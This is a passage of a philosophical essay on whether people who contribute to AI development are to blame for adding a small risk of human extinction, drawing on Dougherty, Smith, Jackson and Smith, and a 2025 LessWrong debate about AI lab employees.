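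Dougherty argues that most people's views about small risks are inconsistent. They think it would be wrong to let Jones die to cure a billion headaches. They also think it is fine to drive a friend to the airport to spare them a tiresome journey, although the drive slightly increases the friend's chance of dying. Dougherty connects the two beliefs with the following case.

Someone has swallowed poison. One antidote will certainly save them but leave them with a headache. The other also cures the headache but has a one-in-a-billion chance of not working at all. If we may give a friend a lift, it seems we may bring the second antidote. Others then swallow the poison, one after another. Our choices for earlier patients don't affect the risk for later ones, so we may bring the second antidote every time. Over a long enough series, it is nearly certain that about one patient in a billion will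 die while the rest are spared headaches. This is the same trade we refused to make when Jones's life was at stake.

Dougherty doesn't claim to know which belief we should give up. He does think it's a mistake to say that we may take the risk a few times but not a billion times. He gives the example of someone who leaves home on a Tuesday and wonders whether the gas is on. Whether to go back depends on the risk and inconvenience that day, not on what happened last week. If the whole series of risks isn't worth taking for the whole series of conveniences, then no single risk is worth taking for its single convenience.

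The argument depends on the risks being independent, and on each death being just as bad whether or not others die. Extinction doesn't meet the second condition, and it can happen only once. If a million people each took the same risk as Leo, and their risks were independent, there would be a 63 percent chance that no one survived.

If anything, that strengthens the argument against Leo. Hardly anyone thinks a million careers in AI are worth a 63 percent chance of extinction. Each further independent risk adds slightly less to the total, so the first career adds the most. So if the whole series isn't worth it, the first career can't be either.

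A defender of Frick's approach could say that the antidote is permissible because each patient would choose it, while Jones would never choose to die to cure other people's headaches. Dougherty replies with a case in which a giant roulette wheel distributes medicine to a billion poisoned people, who also have headaches. We can load it with a billion doses of a medicine that only counteracts the poison, or with a second medicine that also cures headaches, but we can make only a billion minus one doses of the second. Everyone might accept a one-in-a-billion chance of death to cure their headache. But one person would certainly go without a dose and die, and Dougherty thinks it is plainly wrong to choose the second medicine. He acknowledges that some policymakers would disagree.

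### Duties not to kill

Many people think that killing is wrong even when it would produce better results, and some think that preventing smaller harms, however many, could never justify it. An absolute duty not to kill is easy to state when outcomes are certain, but harder to state when they are not, because every drive to the shops might kill someone. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) explains what goes wrong if we express an absolute duty by treating a death as infinitely bad.

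Smith imagines three drugs that will each cure a patient but carry different risks of a fatal reaction: 20 percent, 1 percent and one in 100 million. The doctor should obviously give the third. But infinity multiplied by any of these probabilities is still infinity, so the three drugs come out equally bad, and the doctor may choose any of them. The same reasoning would imply, just as strangely, that halving the danger of an AI project achieves nothing and that a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction is as bad as Ruth's poison.

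Chad Lee-Stronach, whose work Smith builds on, avoids the first problem by measuring deaths and lesser harms on separate scales. The doctor compares the chances of death first and considers headaches only if those chances are equal. This ranks the drugs correctly, but it still forbids driving to a pharmacy, however many headaches that would cure, because the drive might kill somebody. Lee-Stronach therefore also ignores chances of death below some threshold.

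Leo's one-in-a-million risk would probably fall below any threshold that allowed normal life to continue, because a year of ordinary driving carries a much greater chance of killing a pedestrian. So if the threshold depends only on the probability of killing *someone*, Leo is permitted to carry on, and his risk is no more serious than a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Parfit's example of the nuclear engineer is a good reason to reject that conclusion.

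The threshold could instead fall as the number of possible victims rises. Suppose that we may ignore a one-in-10,000 chance of killing one person, and that the threshold for several people is that chance divided by the number who might die. For eight billion people the threshold is one in 80 trillion, and Leo's risk is 80 million times that. But anyone who adjusts the threshold this way is comparing expected deaths, and has given up the idea that a probability can be ignored just because it is small.

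Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised another difficulty in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. This is permissible, let us say, if he means to kill them but not if he is innocent. We allow the shot when the chance of innocence is below 5 percent. Now suppose there are two skiers on different slopes, each with a separate 4 percent chance of being innocent. We may shoot either one. But if we shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is

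1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8 percent,

which is over the limit. We may take each shot, it seems, but not both. A contributor who makes one risky decision after another faces the same puzzle.

It seems better to let the duty weaken gradually as the probability falls. Suppose killing one person is as bad as failing to save ten, and a risk of killing counts in proportion to its probability. Leo's work then counts as 8,000 killings, and only saving at least 80,000 lives in expectation could justify it. The factor of ten is arbitrary, but any factor above one makes the duty stricter than simply adding up expected deaths would.

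This stricter duty could even forbid work that makes everyone safer. The contributor in the earlier example has a 3-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and a 3.5-in-a-million chance of preventing it, so the work saves an expected 4,000 lives on balance. But if one killing counts as much as ten rescues, the 24,000 expected killings outweigh the 28,000 expected rescues many times over. Frick's approach seems more sensible here. The same people bear both chances, so each is half a micromort safer and has no complaint. Surgery can also kill the patient, but we don't require surgeons to save ten patients for each one they lose.

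### What separates a contributor from a killer

The most obvious difference is intention. Ruth may not want anyone to die, but she knows that her act will kill, and criminal law treats that almost as severely as intending to kill. The American Model Penal Code, which has influenced many states' laws, distinguishes both from *recklessness*, which is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and from *negligence*, which is failing to notice such a risk when one should have. Parfit's two shooters presumably meant to kill. Contributors who know that they are adding to the danger are at worst reckless, and those who have never thought about it are at worst negligent.

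Homicide also requires a death. Leo has killed nobody, and he can't be guilty of attempted murder, which generally requires an intention to kill. The nearest offence is reckless endangerment, which covers people who put others in danger of death whether or not anyone dies. But the risk must be substantial, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that one in a million qualifies if "substantial" refers to probability alone. Max has caused deaths, but no court will ever try him. The law is designed for harms that leave witnesses, so its failure to address extinction is poor evidence that risking it is innocent.

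Contributors can also point out that other people make the final decisions. An engineer may improve a model that executives later release against advice. We usually hold people less responsible for what others freely do with their work, as when a locksmith teaches a class and one student becomes a burglar. But the locksmith has no reason to expect that of any particular student, while an AI company hires engineers in order to use what they build. The one-in-a-million estimate should also include the chance that the executives will hold the model back, so contributors can't count the executives' freedom a second time to dismiss the remaining risk.

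An AI system that killed everyone would also be acting in some sense by itself. If a tiger escapes from a private zoo and kills a visitor, we blame the owner, because a tiger can't be to blame. A system sophisticated enough to be a moral agent might be more like an adult child, who is mostly to blame for their own crimes. But unlike parents, AI developers choose their system's aims, and they have heard from experts that it may kill people. Whichever comparison is closer, the contributor knew of the danger that the system would act by itself.

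Orders from an employer are a weak excuse for someone who can resign. A soldier who refuses an order may go to prison, whereas an engineer with rare skills can usually find another well-paid job. An engineer whose visa depends on the employer is under more pressure.

A stronger defence is that the people at risk may also benefit. In the acceleration model, work that brings dangerous AI forward by an hour adds about 1.1 micromorts for everyone. If advanced AI ended all deaths from disease and old age at once, that hour would also remove about 0.86 micromorts for the average person, so the two nearly balance. But they don't balance for each person:

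| | Annual chance of death without AI | Micromorts removed by an hour | Micromorts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| average person | 0.75% | 0.86 | 1.1 |
| someone in their eighties | 5% | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| child | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1.1 |

The annual figures for the old person and the child are round numbers for a rich country. Even with that very generous assumption about medicine, the child bears a hundred times as much risk as the hour removes. Frick would want to tell the child's parents that the work was in their child's interest, but a contributor can't tell them that.

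No one has asked the parents for permission, either. Drivers don't ask pedestrians, but most pedestrians also ride in cars or depend on deliveries, so they impose similar risks on others and benefit from the same system. AI researchers impose a risk of extinction on people, few of whom impose a comparable risk on them. The lack of consent makes a contributor's position worse than that of most people who take small risks with others' lives, and it is the only difference on the list that counts against the contributor.

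### The argument over laboratory employees

Several of these points came up in a heated exchange on the forum LessWrong in 2025, some of it between critics of AI companies and people who work there. The exchange began under Nate Soares's post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which urged people to say openly what they believe about the risk. Geoffrey Miller replied that this was not enough in a comment titled *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working...*. He wanted critics to denounce the technology and the people building it, including those who do safety work at the companies. He argued that we would not limit ourselves to technical objections if someone threatened our children.

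An Anthropic employee who works on model capabilities thought that most AI lab staff were either ordinary people with a vague story about doing good or principled people trying hard to do it. The employee thought that working at an AI company takes less of a moral failing than working at a tobacco company, even though the results could be far worse. Miller answered that tobacco kills about eight million people a year, while superintelligence could kill eight billion. He thought lab staff consider themselves better than tobacco workers mainly because society has spent decades stigmatising the tobacco industry.

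On Miller's numbers, a 10 percent chance of extinction causes as many deaths in expectation as a century of tobacco. But these are totals for whole industries, so they don't measure how much one employee contributes or is to blame. Tobacco kills people who use it as intended, and the evidence has been overwhelming for decades, so a tobacco worker can hardly claim not to know. An AI system would kill people only if something went wrong, and experts disagree about how likely that is. On the other hand, most of tobacco's victims chose to start smoking, while the victims of an AI catastrophe would not have chosen to take the risk.

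The Anthropic employee also thought it made little sense to judge people by a calculation whose premises they don't accept, and gave the example of people who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century. Another participant objected that ignorance doesn't remove responsibility. Someone who works hard to elect a politician they believe in bears some responsibility for putting things right if that politician then causes thousands of deaths. Companies can likewise be liable for defective products even if they followed every safety procedure.

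The employee then agreed that it was reasonable to accuse laboratory staff of "negligence / willful ignorance", and that this could be a serious moral failing. The employee still rejected the word "evil", which suggests that the staff intend the harm. Other critics also distinguished people who do evil things from evil people, and one warned that calling someone evil makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually. An OpenAI employee who works on alignment said that he had chosen his job because he takes the risk seriously, and that comparisons with Nazis made him less willing to talk.

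The examples of the politician and the defective product concern who should repair the damage, which is a separate question from blame. Strict liability makes even a careful company pay because somebody has to, and the company can afford it or buy insurance. Nobody can compensate the victims of extinction. If contributors have a responsibility that doesn't depend on fault, they have to meet it before the catastrophe, for instance by supporting outside inspections or speaking publicly about what they have seen.

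### Believing that the risk is high

If recklessness is worse than negligence, a contributor who believes the work could kill everyone is more to blame than a colleague who has never considered the risk, because the contributor is knowingly risking other people's lives.

Blame depends, though, on whether contributors believe their own work raises or lowers the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent but thinks their work slightly reduces it isn't reckless, provided the belief is honest and they have tested it. The Anthropic employee thought that working on capabilities there lowered the risk, but saw about a 25 percent chance that this was a terrible mistake. A contributor who puts the chance of extinction at only 1 percent, but knows that their work adds to it and continues for the money, is more to blame than the one who puts it at 50 percent.

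If blame depends on what people know, they also seem to have a reason to avoid finding out. An engineer worried about blame could stop reading about the risk. Criminal courts face a similar problem with drug couriers who deliberately never look inside the suitcase, and often treat such deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Dougherty makes blame depend on a person's evidence, though he sets aside people whose beliefs don't match their evidence. If blame depends on evidence, two engineers who ignore the same warnings are equally to blame, even if only one of them was convinced.

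That seems too harsh on someone who has studied the warnings carefully and honestly rejects them. Such a person may be wrong without being negligent, as LeCun may be if the danger is real. An electrician who wires a data centre may never have come across the arguments, and it would be unreasonable to blame them for that. But Anthropic's chief executive has publicly put the chance of disaster at 10 to 25 percent. If a researcher there avoids the subject because the answer might mean losing their job, they are hardly less to blame than a colleague who has calculated the expected harm and carried on.
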